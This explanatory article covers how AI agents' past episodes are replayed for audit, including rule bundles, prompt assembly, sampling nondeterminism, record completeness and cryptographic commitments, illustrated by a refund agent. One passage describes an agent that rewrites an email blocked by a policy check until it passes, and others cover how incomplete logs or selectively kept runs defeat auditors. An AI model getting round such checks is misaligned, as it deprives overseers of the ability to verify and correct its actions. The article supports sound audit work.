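# Replaying AI systems for audit: rules, versions, instructions and environments

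## What it means to replay an AI system

Replaying an AI system means reconstructing a past episode of its behaviour so that someone can examine it. Engineers replay episodes to find faults, and auditors do so to establish what a system did and whether it followed the rules in force at the time. Replaying ordinary software is an old practice and fairly simple, since a program that starts from the same state and receives the same input will usually do the same thing again. Large language models, which produce text by repeatedly predicting what comes next, are harder to replay because their output is partly random, their suppliers replace them often, and much of the text they receive never appears on the user's screen.

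Suppose a customer orders a kettle from an online shop and asks for a refund 34 days later. The shop handles such requests with an agent, a language model that acts through tools over several steps. This agent can look up orders and issue refunds. It looks up the order and replies that the 30-day return period is over. Three months later, an auditor asks what happened. By then the shop has rewritten its returns policy, the model's supplier has released a newer model, and the order database lists the purchase as closed.

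Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Agents*, reduce the auditor's task to asking what happened, whether the system complied with policy, and who or what was responsible. They argue that answering these questions depends on whether the system itself produced and kept enough trustworthy evidence while it ran. The Regulatory Review's *Effective AI Oversight Through Proof Drills* (2026) proposes a regular exercise similar to the kettle audit, in which an overseer picks one case where a model's output changed a consequential step and asks for the whole file on it.

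### Four things the shop would need

The *rule bundle* is the set of policies, permissions, filters and settings that governed the agent at a given moment, stored as one identified package. For the kettle, it would hold the 30-day limit and perhaps a ceiling on the refunds that the agent may issue without a human. Open Policy Agent, an open-source program that decides for other programs whether to allow an action, is a close model from ordinary software. Its bundles are single archives of policy and data files, with a manifest that can carry a revision identifier (Open Policy Agent, *Management APIs*). Its decision logs hold the input and result of each decision together with the bundle's revision, so an auditor can trace an old decision to the rules that produced it (Open Policy Agent, *Managing OPA*). *VeriWeave Govern* (2026) applies the same principle to AI agents. Its historical replay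 ties an old request to the hash of the old policy (a short fingerprint computed from the file's contents), while live requests go to the bundle now active. The auditor should judge the refusal by the rules in force at the time, even if the shop's policy has since changed.

The *version history* is the dated record of every change to the model, rules, prompts, tools and serving software. The auditor uses it to find which rule bundle and which model snapshot (a fixed set of model weights with its own identifier) were live at the minute of the refusal.

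The *compiled instruction set* is the final set of instructions that the machine acted on. For a language model, it is the complete sequence of tokens (the words and word fragments that a model reads and writes) that the model received after the software combined rules, templates, retrieved text and conversation. If a customer types two sentences, the model may receive several thousand words.

The *replay environment* is a contained copy of the software, data and tool responses in which the episode can run again. Without one, a new lookup of the kettle order returns today's database entry. Such copies can miss state that nobody recorded. In *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, Liu and Lu (2026) tried to replay 71 failed agent runs in AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps. 42 runs passed their checks when they restored the declared settings, and 68 passed when they also reset the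 random-number generator before each interaction. Most of the difference was in printed output, not in what the runs did to the database.

None of these four names has a standard definition. *NovaFabric* (Seyedkazemi Ardebili, 2026), which describes an open-source recorder for agents, calls the stored run a "Run Capsule" and the signed export for an auditor an "Evidence Bundle". *Repair or Resample?* (2026), on debugging groups of cooperating agents, uses "replay bundle" for recorded events, not specifically for policies. The categories can also overlap. For example, a refund ceiling written into the prompt belongs to both the rule bundle and the compiled instruction set.

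To replay an AI system, the stored files have to be linked to one another. *Reliable Before Profitable* (2026) tested this on 44 records from agents that develop trading strategies. All 44 decisions could be replayed when the files kept their links and their order by workflow stage, but none could be replayed from the same files without that organisation.

### Tokens, temperature and the harness

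Given a sequence of tokens, a language model computes a score for every token that could come next. A formula turns the scores into probabilities:

p(i) = exp(z(i)/T) / Σ exp(z(j)/T)

Here z(i) is the score of token i, the sum runs over all candidate tokens j, and T is the *temperature*, a setting that sharpens or flattens the distribution. Suppose the text so far is "Refund request:" and the only candidates are "declined", with a score of 2, and "approved", with a score of 1. At a temperature of 1, the probability of "declined" is 73%. At 0.5 it rises to 88%, and at 2 it falls to 62%. Below about 0.1, the higher-scoring token is chosen almost every time, as Huyen (2024) shows with a similar example. A temperature of zero would mean dividing by zero, so software usually handles that setting by taking the top-scoring token.

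The serving software then draws one token according to the probabilities, adds it to the sequence and repeats the process. It draws using a pseudorandom number generator, whose entire output is determined by one starting number, the *seed*. In theory, the same weights, tokens, temperature and seed therefore give the same text.

Hosted models have never been fully repeatable. OpenAI's *Reproducible outputs with the seed parameter* (2023) offered a "best effort" at repeatable sampling and a fingerprint that identified the server configuration. Microsoft's *Reproducible output* warns that some variation is not uncommon even when the seed and fingerprint both match. Thinking Machines Lab, quoted by Willison, found that one reason is server load, which changes how many requests a server processes together and can thereby alter the result of any one of them.

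Some providers no longer offer controls such as temperature and seed. According to Anthropic's *Migration guide*, Claude Opus 5 rejects any request that sets temperature to a non-default value, and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* tells developers to omit the setting. A user's post in the OpenAI forum thread *Is the seed parameter getting deprecated?* reports that OpenAI has deprecated the seed parameter and left it out of its newer interface, though this is one customer's account. Organisations that run their own servers have more control. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes open-source serving software with a seed for each request, which makes output repeatable even above temperature zero.

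A bare model only produces text. The *harness* is the software around it that assembles its input, runs its tool calls and stores its state. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) explains how this works in OpenAI's coding agent. The harness gathers instructions, tool descriptions and the user's message and sends them to the model. If the model outputs a tool call, the harness executes it, appends the result to the input and calls the model again. The loop ends when the model produces a message for the user instead. The kettle case would take at least two passes, one ending in the order lookup and one in the refusal. The stored sequence of inputs, reasoning, tool calls and results is the *transcript*. It can differ from what happened in the world. In an example from Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, an agent says it has booked a flight, but the database may hold no reservation.

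In Bolin's account, the harness sends the provider's server a structured list rather than a finished prompt. The server arranges the items and adds its own system message. When a conversation grows too long, the server can also replace earlier turns with a shorter list that includes an encrypted item. An organization that logged everything it sent would therefore still lack the full compiled instruction set for an audit.

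### Three kinds of replay

Authors use the word "replay" for procedures that have little in common. In *Replayable Financial Agents*, Khatchadourian (2026) uses it to mean running an agent again under a stated configuration and comparing the result with retained records. *The Log is the Agent* (2026) uses it to mean rebuilding an agent's state from a log, using stored responses instead of calling the model again. Both procedures are useful to the kettle auditor, but they answer different questions.

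*Re-execution* means running the model again on the same inputs and checking whether it gives the same output, to test whether the original output came from that system. If the shop claims that a certain model snapshot wrote a refusal letter, the auditor can give that snapshot the compiled instruction set and compare its output with the letter. A match is stronger evidence when the text is longer. A one-word "declined" would usually match by chance, but another model would be unlikely to produce the same two hundred words. A mismatch is harder to interpret, because an outsider can't tell whether it comes from a forged letter, a silently updated model or ordinary numerical variation. For this reason Seyedkazemi Ardebili calls running a hosted model again "a new experiment, not a reproduction". That is right for a service whose provider changes the model, but too strong for a model on the auditor's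 own machine.

Replaying a hosted model can also change its input without the auditor knowing. Claude Fable 5.2 returns its reasoning in blocks that work only in the account that produced them or a linked one. If an auditor resends the shop's stored conversation from an unrelated account, Anthropic's interface drops those blocks and the request still succeeds. The response doesn't indicate the change unless the auditor has switched on an optional notice.

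*Recorded replay* means stepping through the episode with the stored model and tool responses, without running the model again, to see what happened at each step. *The Log is the Agent* describes a system that computes a hash of each request and, if it matches a recorded hash, returns the recorded response. A strict mode compares the new stream of events with the old and stops at the first difference. *Repair or Resample?* sets out when recorded replay works. The task, code and configuration must stay fixed; the software between the model calls must be deterministic, though the model itself need not be; the log must contain every response, outside input and scheduling decision that affected the run; and the replay must check each request against the record before returning the stored response.

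*The Log is the Agent* treats a clean strict replay as proof that the run is reproducible. This is true of the harness and the sequence of events, but the model's outputs are copied from the log. *Proof of Execution* (2026) defines fidelity more carefully, as internal consistency under the recorded context, which implies nothing about the outside world at the time of the replay. An auditor can therefore see the order lookup return a date and the refusal follow from it, but can't tell from the replay whether the model would refuse if it were run again.

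A *statistical re-run* repeats the same situation many times to estimate how often a behaviour occurs. A single refusal might be what the agent usually does or a one-in-fifty accident, and the shop's liability to its other customers may depend on which it is. Small numbers of runs can mislead. Khatchadourian considers an agent that gives one answer with probability 0.9 and another with probability 0.1. The chance that k runs all agree is 0.9^k + 0.1^k, which is 73% for three runs and about 43% for eight, so three refusals in a row are weak evidence of consistency. Even twenty refusals out of twenty are compatible, at the usual 95% confidence, with an agent that approves the request about one time in seven.

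The auditor also has to decide what counts as the same behaviour. Khatchadourian ran Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model, three times on each of 50 synthetic data-quality problems. The final decision was the same in all three runs for 84% of the problems, but the ordered sequence of tools was the same for only 26%. Because a fresh run may take a new path, a list of stored tool responses is no longer enough. If the agent looks up the customer's earlier returns on its fifth run, which it never did in the original, the replay environment has to supply a response.

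### Reproducing a behaviour and explaining it

Suppose the shop kept everything, and the auditor runs the old snapshot on the old tokens and gets the same refusal word for word. The auditor now has good evidence of where the letter came from, but still doesn't know why the model refused. The lookup tool may have returned the order date when the 30 days should have run from delivery. Or the date may have been right, and the model was reacting to a rude message. The replay would be identical in both cases. Nian and colleagues point out that a trace records what each step did, but the reader has to infer what the step relied on.

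In one case from Khatchadourian's experiment, the agent encountered a record with a negative trade price and decided to quarantine it in all three runs. In only one run, it also called a tool that escalates the problem to a human. The stored tool names show that the runs differed, but not why.

To find a cause, the auditor has to do a statistical re-run with one thing changed. If the agent refuses 95 times in 100 with the order date and 4 times in 100 with the delivery date, the date made the difference, whatever happened inside the model. Changing only one thing can be hard. Claude Fable 5.2 returns an error if a request edits an earlier turn of a stored conversation and includes the original reasoning that came after it. Anthropic's guide offers the option of dropping the reasoning, but then the auditor has changed two things.

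Auditors do not always need a replay to explain what a system did. If the compiled instruction set contains a paragraph from an obsolete policy page with a 14-day limit, most auditors would consider the matter largely settled before running anything.

The three procedures make different demands on what the shop has kept:

| | Re-execution | Recorded replay | Statistical re-run |
|---|---|---|---|
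| **Rule bundle** | Needed for filters and permissions that act outside the model | Needed if the harness repeats its checks | Needed in full, since new paths can trigger other rules |
| **Version history** | Must identify the exact model snapshot and serving software | Must identify the harness; the model need not be available | Must identify the model snapshot and the harness |
| **Compiled instruction set** | Needed token for token | Needed to show what the model received at each step | Needed as the starting point; later steps produce new ones |
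| **Replay environment** | Not needed for a single model call | Stored responses are enough | Must answer new tool calls and reset between runs |

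## What a record must contain for replay to work

An auditor can repeat a past run only with a record of everything that determined it. For ordinary programs that do one thing at a time, *Execution replay and debugging* (Ronsse, De Bosschere and Chassin de Kergommeaux, 2000) lists the code and the input. Input here includes the initial contents of memory, whatever the program reads from disk, keyboard or network, and the time it gets from the operating system. If something interrupts the program, the record also needs the exact moment of the interruption.

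### A run as a function

For a language model it helps to divide the input further. A run is then a function of five things:

Y = F(W, I, S, N, E)

Y is everything the model wrote, including its tool calls. W is the weights, and I is the compiled instruction set at the start of the run. S is the sampling state, which consists of the random numbers drawn and settings such as temperature. N is the numerical configuration, meaning the hardware, serving software and grouping of requests that fix the order of arithmetic operations. E is the outside responses from tools, databases and clocks during the run. F is the code that connects these, mainly the harness, and the auditor needs the version that ran. Khatchadourian includes in F the parser, which turns the model's text into a tool call, and the rule for when the agent stops.

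If the record lacks any of the five components, re-execution is unreliable. Two runs can share four components, differ in the fifth and end differently. A record that omits the fifth is identical for both runs, so nobody can tell from it alone which output to expect.

Such pairs are easy to construct for the refused kettle refund. A newer snapshot of the model might refer a 34-day-old order to a human where the older one refused the refund. A template that includes an instruction to be generous to loyal customers could reverse the answer to the same message. If "declined" has a probability of 73%, a random draw of 0.70 produces "declined" and a draw of 0.75 produces "approved". If the lookup tool returns the delivery date, 28 days ago, instead of the order date, the refund is within the limit.

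The numerical configuration is the least obvious part of the record. Computers round after each operation, so the order of a sum can change its result. In standard double-precision arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. When two tokens have almost the same score, a difference that small can change which one ranks first, and the rest of the output then follows from different text. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026), which looks for the causes of agents' failures, reports that hosted models vary for this reason even at temperature zero. A local model that handled one request at a time with a fixed seed replayed exactly.

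Some omissions are harmless. For example, if the software always takes the top-scoring token, the random draws are irrelevant. But the auditor has to know that the software used this setting, which is itself part of S.

Few deployers can record all five components, because a customer of a hosted model sees neither the weights nor the numerical configuration. They can still store the model's output and treat it as another outside response. *Causal Agent Replay* does this, and also measures how often a fresh call leads to the same action. *AgentRewind* (2026), a system for returning an agent to an earlier point in its work, keeps such a record, with one entry for each model call or tool call. A model entry holds the messages, parameters, tool descriptions and response, and a tool entry holds the tool's name, its arguments, the returned value and any error. This is enough for recorded replay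 but not for re-execution, which also requires the weights and numerical configuration.

Recording whole calls has a drawback, which Ronsse and colleagues described long before anyone built such agents. Replay faithfully reproduces everything above the level of the recording but gives no information about what happened below it. For example, the auditor can see that the model wrote "declined", but not how close it came to writing "approved".

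*LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes* (2026) questions whether auditors need exact repetition and argues that an organisation should instead be able to show why its process accepted a result. To do so, the organisation must keep linked records of the input state, the files and outside interactions involved, the check that the result had to pass and the state that followed. The model need not run again, but these records can be harder to capture because the check often takes place outside the model's input and output, where a recorder of model calls would miss it.

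### What a verdict requires

Nian and colleagues start from the auditor's verdict and work back to the record. A defensible verdict, in their account, has five parts:

V = (s, c, ν, r, σ)

Here s is the action under audit and c is the context in which it happened. The finding ν is either "comply" or "violate", under a stated policy. The component or chain of components responsible is r, and σ is the guarantee that protects the record against alteration. Each part depends on a different property of the system's records:

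| Property | Part of the verdict | Main measures |
|---|---|---|
| **Action recoverability** | Action (s) | Share of relevant actions in the record; share of the necessary fields that survive for each recorded action |
| **Lifecycle coverage** | Context (c) | Share of phases, such as retries and approvals, in the record; amount of activity in the missing phases |
| **Policy checkability** | Finding (ν) | Share of policies that the record can decide; delay between a violation and the time when the record reveals it |
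| **Responsibility attribution** | Responsible party (r) | Share of actions with a complete chain back to whoever started them; average length of the recovered chain |
| **Evidence integrity** | Guarantee (σ) | Four-level scale from no protection to signed entries; time needed to verify the record |

The measures come in pairs because a gap may not show up in a single number. Suppose reconstructing a tool call takes four fields (name, arguments, result and time), and the refund agent's log lists every call but records only its name. The log then covers 100% of the actions but only 25% of the necessary fields. Similarly, a record that shows nine of ten phases may be missing one step or a thousand.

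A record needs context because the same action can be innocent or suspicious. In one of the paper's examples, a policy check blocks an agent's email, the agent rewrites it, and a human approves the second version. If the log holds only the email that went out, the auditor cannot tell whether the agent passed the check on its first attempt or found a way around it.

A system counts as auditable when it meets thresholds on seven of the measures. Nian and colleagues leave the thresholds to each deployment and give no method for choosing them, so two auditors could disagree about the same log. They also argue only informally that five properties are enough.

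### One missing field

The framework covers policies that a machine can check, such as a rule that a certain tool requires prior approval. Checking a record against such a policy gives one of three outcomes: comply, violate or *undecidable*, written ⊥. Undecidable here means that the record lacks information needed to check the policy, not that the problem is undecidable in the computer science sense.

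The paper's Proposition 1 describes when this third outcome is unavoidable. Let L be the record, π a policy, F_π the set of fields that π requires, and S_π the non-empty set of steps whose records could help to decide π. If some field in F_π is missing from the record of every step in S_π, then π(L) = ⊥, because deciding π requires every field in F_π to be recovered from at least one of those steps.

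Suppose the shop lets its agent refund up to $100 alone and requires a human to approve anything larger in advance. The agent refunds $180 for a coffee machine. To check the rule, the auditor needs the amount, the time of the refund and the time of the approval. The log has the first two, but staff give their approvals in a separate chat program, and the log has no field for them. The auditor therefore can't tell whether the agent followed the rule, and the outcome is ⊥. Logging ten million more events in the same format wouldn't change that, and the same is true of every other rule that requires an approval time. If four of the shop's ten rules require one, the auditor can decide at most 60% of the rules from the record.

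Replay would not show whether anyone had approved the refund in the chat program, even if the auditor had all five components of the run and could reproduce the refund call token for token. A trustworthy entry with the amount and both times would settle the question without running a model. Reproducing a run and judging it therefore require different but overlapping records.

An empty field can be more informative than a missing one. If the log had an approval field and it was blank for the coffee machine refund, the auditor could find a violation, provided the software always fills it in when someone approves a refund. Without that assurance, the blank could mean either that nobody approved the refund or that nobody recorded the approval. Nian and colleagues acknowledge the same ambiguity in their measure of lifecycle coverage and suggest that systems may need explicit markers for the start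 and end of each phase.

The paper calls the proposition "not a deep result", and it follows almost directly from the paper's definition of decidability, which is stricter than common sense. A $20 refund complies with the shop's rule whether or not anyone approved it, but under the definition the outcome is still ⊥ because a required field is missing. An auditor would do better to ask, case by case, whether the missing value could change the finding, as it could for the coffee machine.

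### The evidence for the framework

Nian and colleagues support their position with three separate studies, all of which use tools that they built themselves.

To estimate how common gaps in agents' records are, researchers scanned six open-source agent projects, including OpenHands and SWE-agent, with Agent Audit, a program that examines source code without running it. The scan produced 617 security findings, of which 269 (44%) were critical. Nearly two-thirds of the findings concerned tools that accept unchecked input from the model. The researchers reason that a system that fails basic security checks is unlikely to keep trustworthy records. This is plausible, but the evidence is indirect because the scan looked for security flaws rather than missing log fields. Raw counts from such scans can also be misleading. When a later version of the program produced 680 findings in OpenClaw, an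 open-source assistant, automatic sorting classed 615 of them as likely false alarms.

Aegis, a firewall for agents, intercepts each tool call before it runs. It checks the call against policy, then allows it, blocks it or refers it to a human, and writes a signed record. Over 1,000 consecutive calls, it added a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds, and 23.1 milliseconds at the 99th percentile. A typical model response takes between 1 and 30 seconds, so the added delay is little reason not to keep such records. Aegis also blocked all 48 attacks in a curated set and wrongly flagged 1.2% of 500 harmless calls. Its records identify the immediate caller, but not always the full chain of delegation behind the call.

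The remaining study tests what an auditor can recover when logs are missing. Its method hides a statistical signal in each agent's choice of tokens, so an auditor with the key can later work out which agent wrote which passage. In groups of four to six agents, the method attributed 82% to 87% of tokens correctly. In a harder test that removed all agent identifiers, the reported attribution was 21.5% to 24.5%, against 0% to 4.2% for other methods. Picking one of four to six agents at random would be right 17% to 25% of the time, so if the score counts correct picks, this result is close to chance.

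Even when the method works, it cannot recover a tool's arguments or an approval, and the operator has to switch it on before the run. No later analysis can restore a field that is missing from every entry and left no trace elsewhere. None of the three studies carries out a complete audit of a deployed system.

### A theorem about replay

*Proof of Execution* gives conditions under which replay must succeed. It describes a run as a triple (C, T, R). The contract C states who may do what, under which policy and when. T is the stream of signed events. The replay context R holds versions or fingerprints of the planner, model, policy and memory, along with the tool descriptions, random seeds and recorded external inputs. A checker tests the triple against rules. For instance, every action with an effect must first be authorised, a denied action must have no effect, and each event's declared inputs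 must agree with R.

The theorem states that replay gives the same final result and lasting changes as the original run if three conditions hold: the triple passes the checker, the interpreter that carries out the steps is deterministic, and every event declares everything it depends on. The proof goes event by event. The contract and the replay context fix the starting state, so both runs begin in the same state. If the runs are in the same state just before an event, the event gets the same declared inputs in both and has no undeclared ones, so a deterministic interpreter produces the same next state. The two runs are therefore in the same state after every event, including the last.

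This rests on seven assumptions, which the paper also uses for a broader security result. It assumes that nobody can forge a signature or find two files with the same fingerprint. It also assumes that a single gateway makes all authorisation decisions, and that neither the gateway nor the recorder is compromised. Finally, it assumes that every lasting effect has a recorded event, every event declares all its dependencies, and the recorder's clock never runs backwards. Under the security result, an attacker's chance of getting a bad run past the checker is at most the chance of breaking the cryptography plus three terms, for unrecorded effects, undeclared dependencies and clock failures. The paper gives no values for these terms, which depend on how well a company runs its systems.

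A company can do something about unrecorded effects. The paper proves that none will occur if only one component holds the credentials to make lasting changes, and if that component waits for the recorder's sealed acknowledgement before each change. It has no corresponding proof for undeclared dependencies, which it sorts into three classes:

- *Deterministic* dependencies always give the same result. Checking whether 34 is more than 30 is an example, and the replay can simply do it again.
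- *Capturable* dependencies may change, but the replay can use a saved copy. The order lookup belongs here.
- *Uncaptured* dependencies can change and have no saved copy, such as a live fraud score that the refund tool fetches and discards. The theorem does not cover runs that rely on them.

A language model is deterministic on a machine where the auditor controls the seed and the numerical configuration, capturable if the deployer stores its output, and uncaptured otherwise. For most hosted models, the theorem guarantees recorded replay at best. Capturing also takes space. In the paper's prototype, a standard run of eight events compresses to about 1.1 kilobytes, but saving the inputs of an agent that reads long documents may add ten to a hundred times as much.

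### Committing in advance

A complete record can still mislead if its owner chose which run to keep. Suppose the agent refuses a certain kind of request one time in ten. A shop that wants a refusal has a 65% chance of getting at least one if it runs the request ten times. It can then keep a run that ended in refusal and delete the others. The remaining record would contain all five components and replay perfectly.

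Kroll, Huey and colleagues (2017), in *Accountable Algorithms*, examine this problem for automated government decisions such as tax audits and visa lotteries. They point out that any outcome a random process could have produced looks valid, however unlikely it was. Publishing the source code does not rule out cheating, because the code does not show whether the agency used it in a particular case or how many times the agency ran it. With machine learning, the code shows how the system learned but not the rule it learned.

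Their solution is for the agency to bind itself beforehand with *cryptographic commitments*. To commit to a document, the agency publishes a short string that reveals nothing about it. When the agency later discloses the document, anyone can verify that it matches the string. The agency commits to its decision rule before it knows the cases. It also bases all random choices on a single seed that outsiders can contribute to. After each decision, it commits to the inputs and the outcome.

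A *zero-knowledge proof*, which establishes a statement without revealing the facts behind it, can then show that the committed rule, applied to the committed inputs, gives the committed outcome, so the agency does not always have to disclose its source code. If someone challenges a decision, a court can order the agency to reveal what it committed to.

Kroll and colleagues work this out for the US Diversity Visa Lottery, which awards 50,000 permanent-resident visas a year. The State Department's software apparently took its random numbers from the operating system, so nobody could repeat a draw. Programming errors and lax management led the Department to announce incorrect results in the 2012 lottery. In the proposed redesign, the Department would publish commitments to its code and to all the applications, and would build the seed partly from values outside its control, such as a public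 drawing. If the Department knew the seed too early, it could work out the winning positions and arrange the applications to choose who won.

The shop could similarly commit in advance to its rule bundle, its model snapshot and a random value, then compute each seed from that value and the order number. Each request would then have only one legitimate run. This works only if the shop controls the sampling state and the numerical configuration, which rules out hosted models that accept no seed.

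Commitments also do not prevent every kind of fraud. An agency can publish one that it is unable to open, or enter invented applicants in the lottery and give their places to its friends. A commitment does not make the rule a good one either. Kim (2017), in *Auditing Algorithms for Discrimination*, replies that bias often comes from broader social processes and not from the code, so technical tools alone cannot prevent discriminatory outcomes. Kroll and colleagues partly agree, since they claim only to show that a rule was applied consistently and leave its merits to policymakers.

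### Why nobody can prove that a record is complete

Kroll and colleagues add in a footnote that their commitments work only if the system captures every interaction with its environment as an explicit input. *Chronicle* (2026), a tool that turns recorded agent runs into software tests, depends on the same condition for each call. Its replay is faithful as long as a call's output depends only on the recorded input, which is not the case when the call reads a clock or a database.

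An auditor cannot establish that the condition holds by examining the record. *Proof of Execution* includes a counterexample in which an event reads a hidden input, all the declared inputs match, the checker passes the run, and the replay diverges. Suppose the refund tool calculates the age of an order from the server's clock, and nobody records the time it read. A customer returns a toaster after 20 days and gets a refund. When the auditor reruns the tool three months later, the order appears to be about 110 days old, and the tool rejects the refund. The log would be exactly the same if the tool had taken the date from the recorded request, so the auditor cannot detect the problem from the log.

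Examining the software helps more. Kroll and colleagues describe software verification, which uses mathematical proof to show that a program has a given property, and researchers have verified entire operating systems this way. Trying to prove that the refund tool reads only its arguments would reveal that it also reads the clock. But such proofs show only that software matches a specification. They also rest on a description of the processor and other layers beneath the program, and that description can be wrong.

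*Engineering Record And Replay For Deployability* (O'Callahan, Jones and colleagues, 2017) states the usual condition that replay will match if the recording has captured all inputs and sources of randomness. The engineers working on rr, a program that records and replays ordinary Linux software, kept finding ones they had overlooked. One processor instruction returned the number of the core running the program, which affected behaviour deep inside a standard library. Hardware counters counted some instructions twice. Other programs wrote to shared memory at unpredictable moments.

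The developers dealt with these problems one at a time by restricting programs to a single core, patching instructions and disabling direct access to the graphics processor. Large language models usually run on graphics processors, so rr's approach would not capture their arithmetic. An attempt to adapt rr to ARM chips failed because events invisible to a program could affect how its memory operations behaved.

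Agent replay has the same difficulty. *Repair or Resample?* replayed 536 failed runs three times each, using stored responses up to a chosen point and live calls after it. All 1,608 replays reproduced the stored part exactly, but the original failure recurred in only 80.78% of them, compared with 67.97% when the agents started from scratch. The temperature was zero throughout. The researchers could not tell how much of the remaining variation came from the model, later steps or outside state, and their records did not identify the model version on the provider's server.

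Engineers can still test a record by replaying it and looking for differences, but they learn little if conditions haven't changed. A replay of the toaster refund an hour after the event would succeed because the clock would barely have moved. Replaying it on another machine with the date set three months ahead would reveal the fault.

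## Recovering the rules and instructions that were in force

Some of the rules behind an old decision can be in a policy file that ordinary software enforces, some in the text that the model read, and some in the model's weights, as a result of training. The kettle shop may still have its policy file. It is less likely to have the text that the model read, because the harness assembles that text anew for each call and may discard it afterwards.

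### How a harness builds the instructions

To save money, the shop caps each request at 7,000 tokens. The customer has already asked about two other orders in the same chat, so the conversation is long by the time the agent refuses the refund. The harness and the provider's server then build the compiled instruction set roughly as follows, though the order varies between systems.

1. The provider's server puts its own instructions ahead of whatever the shop sends, as in Bolin's account of OpenAI's coding agent.
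2. The harness takes the shop's prompt template and fills in the date, the customer's name and their loyalty tier. This comes to 900 tokens.
3. It adds descriptions of the order lookup and the refund tool, another 700 tokens. A phrase in a description, such as "for orders under 30 days old", works as a rule even if nobody filed it as one.
4. It searches the shop's help pages for passages that match the customer's message and inserts the best three, at 1,500 tokens.
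5. It adds 100 tokens of stored memory, such as a note that the customer returned two items in March.
6. It adds the conversation so far, including earlier tool calls and their results. This takes 4,500 tokens and brings the total to 7,700.
7. Because the request is now 700 tokens too long, the harness drops the oldest messages until it fits. One of them is the customer's opening message, which mentioned that the kettle took six days to arrive.
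8. A *chat template* turns the list of messages into one continuous string, with markers that show where each speaker's turn begins and ends. With a hosted model, the server does this.
9. The *tokenizer*, the program that splits text into tokens, converts the string into a sequence of numbers. Only this sequence reaches the model.

The model never received the delivery date. The customer's screen still shows the opening message that contained it, so an auditor who read the chat history would conclude that the model had ignored the date.

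### Why the template is not enough

Many organisations keep their prompt templates under version control, but one template can produce different prompts. xAI's GitHub page lists the published prompts for its chatbot, Grok, as Jinja, a language for writing text with blanks and conditions. Volcengine's *Grok 和 Claude 的 prompt 提示词学习*, a Chinese-language guide, reproduces part of the Grok 3 file. One switch removes the line about searching the web. Another adds a passage on memory, which has two versions depending on whether the user can manage individual memories, and one of those has different wording for phones and computers. With two possibilities for search and four for memory, this short passage can produce eight different texts, and the file doesn't record which one the model received for any particular reply.

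The shop could rebuild the text later from the template and the stored values, but some of what went into the original will have changed. The search that returned three help pages in September may return different ones in December. Truncation can change too, because it depends on token counts. With a newer tokenizer, the customer's opening message might fit under the cap when it didn't before.

Even a saved copy of the text may not be enough for re-execution. A model may write "refund" as two tokens in one turn, and the tokenizer may encode the same letters as a single token in the next, which changes the model's input without changing the text. Someone who runs their own model can avoid this by saving the token IDs, but a customer of a hosted model can usually save only the exact request they sent.

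Keeping only the finished text would also be a mistake, because it may not show where each sentence came from. If the compiled instructions include a 14-day limit, it matters whether the shop's prompt writer put it there or the search pulled it from an outdated help page. The shop therefore needs to keep the template, the values and the finished text, with the boundaries between the parts marked.

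Providers' public documents rarely fill these gaps. In January 2026, OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* announced a new system prompt meant to make GPT-5.2 Instant's default personality more conversational, but did not include the prompt. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that OpenAI tries to keep details such as internal token formats out of its public rules, because they can change even if the intended behaviour stays the same.

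### A manifest for the refund agent

A *manifest* is a list of everything that went into an episode, with an identifier and, where possible, a fingerprint for each item. Policy software offers a pattern to copy. In Open Policy Agent's *Bundles*, a signed bundle carries a list of its files and a hash of each one. The program refuses to activate the bundle if any file has changed, or if the files present don't exactly match the list. A manifest for the call that produced the kettle refusal might look like this:

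| Item | Identifier | Fingerprint or value kept with it |
|---|---|---|
| **Episode** | Case 2071, call 2, 2 September 2026, 14:06:31 UTC | Link to the manifest for call 1 |
| **Rule bundle** | Refund rules, revision 118 | Hash of the archive |
| **Model** | Name of the dated snapshot | Provider's request number and any server fingerprint; hash of the weights if the shop runs the model itself |
| **Harness** | Release 4.7 | Hash of the installed software |
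| **Provider instructions** | "Held by provider" | None available |
| **Deployer prompt** | Template, version 31 | Hash of the template; every value filled in |
| **Tool descriptions** | Order lookup, version 6; refund, version 9 | Hash of the descriptions as sent |
| **Retrieved documents** | Help pages 12, 40 and 77, with versions | Hash of each passage; version of the search index |
| **Stored memory** | Customer note 5 | Hash of the note as inserted |
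| **Conversation** | Message numbers, in order | Hash of each message; numbers of the dropped messages |
| **Chat template and tokenizer** | Version of each, or "held by provider" | Hash of each file, if available |
| **Settings** | Temperature, seed, reasoning level | Actual values as well as labels |
| **Compiled instruction set** | Token count | Hash of the token sequence or, for a hosted model, of the exact request |

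The model entry has to name a snapshot because some model names are pointers that can be moved from one snapshot to another. According to OpenAI's *Changelog*, the company moved the name "chat-latest" to a newer snapshot on 24 November 2026 and will keep moving it. A log that contains only that name doesn't identify the snapshot used. The weights or serving software can also change under a fixed name.

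Labels for settings have the same weakness. On 10 January 2026, OpenAI accidentally reduced the "Extended" thinking time for GPT-5.2 in ChatGPT, and it restored the old level on 4 February. The label stayed the same throughout, so a user who had recorded "Extended" for each conversation would have had no sign of the change.

The shop should hash the exact bytes of a prompt, because an extra space or a reordered list can change the tokens. For structured data files, Open Policy Agent sorts the fields alphabetically before hashing, so that spacing and field order do not affect the result. That is sensible for a policy engine, but hashing a prompt this way could miss changes that affect the tokens.

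A hash can confirm that a file is the right one but can't restore a missing file, so the shop must also keep the files. Much of this material is the same from one call to the next, so one stored copy of the tool descriptions can serve thousands of manifests. The shop needs further measures to prove that nobody altered the manifest afterwards.

### Checking an old decision against the old policy

Exact replay is routine for rules that ordinary software enforces. Suppose the agent must check with the policy engine Open Policy Agent whether a refund is allowed before it answers a customer. On 2 September the policy allowed refunds on orders up to 30 days old. The engine received an order age of 34 days and returned "deny".

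In Open Policy Agent's *Decision Logs*, each logged decision has a unique number, which the engine also returns with its answer. The auditor uses this number to find the kettle entry, fetches the bundle revision listed there, checks its hashes and loads it into the same version of the engine. The stored input should then produce "deny" again. If the shop has since extended its limit to 45 days, the same input produces "allow" under today's policy.

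An auditor can easily replay a decision under the wrong rules. Styra DAS, a commercial console for Open Policy Agent, has a replay button next to each logged decision that, according to Styra's *Overview*, applies the current policy to the old input. This helps a developer who is considering a policy change, but it would mislead an auditor who took it for a reconstruction. The console also keeps archived decisions for only 14 days by default, so the kettle entry would have disappeared long before December.

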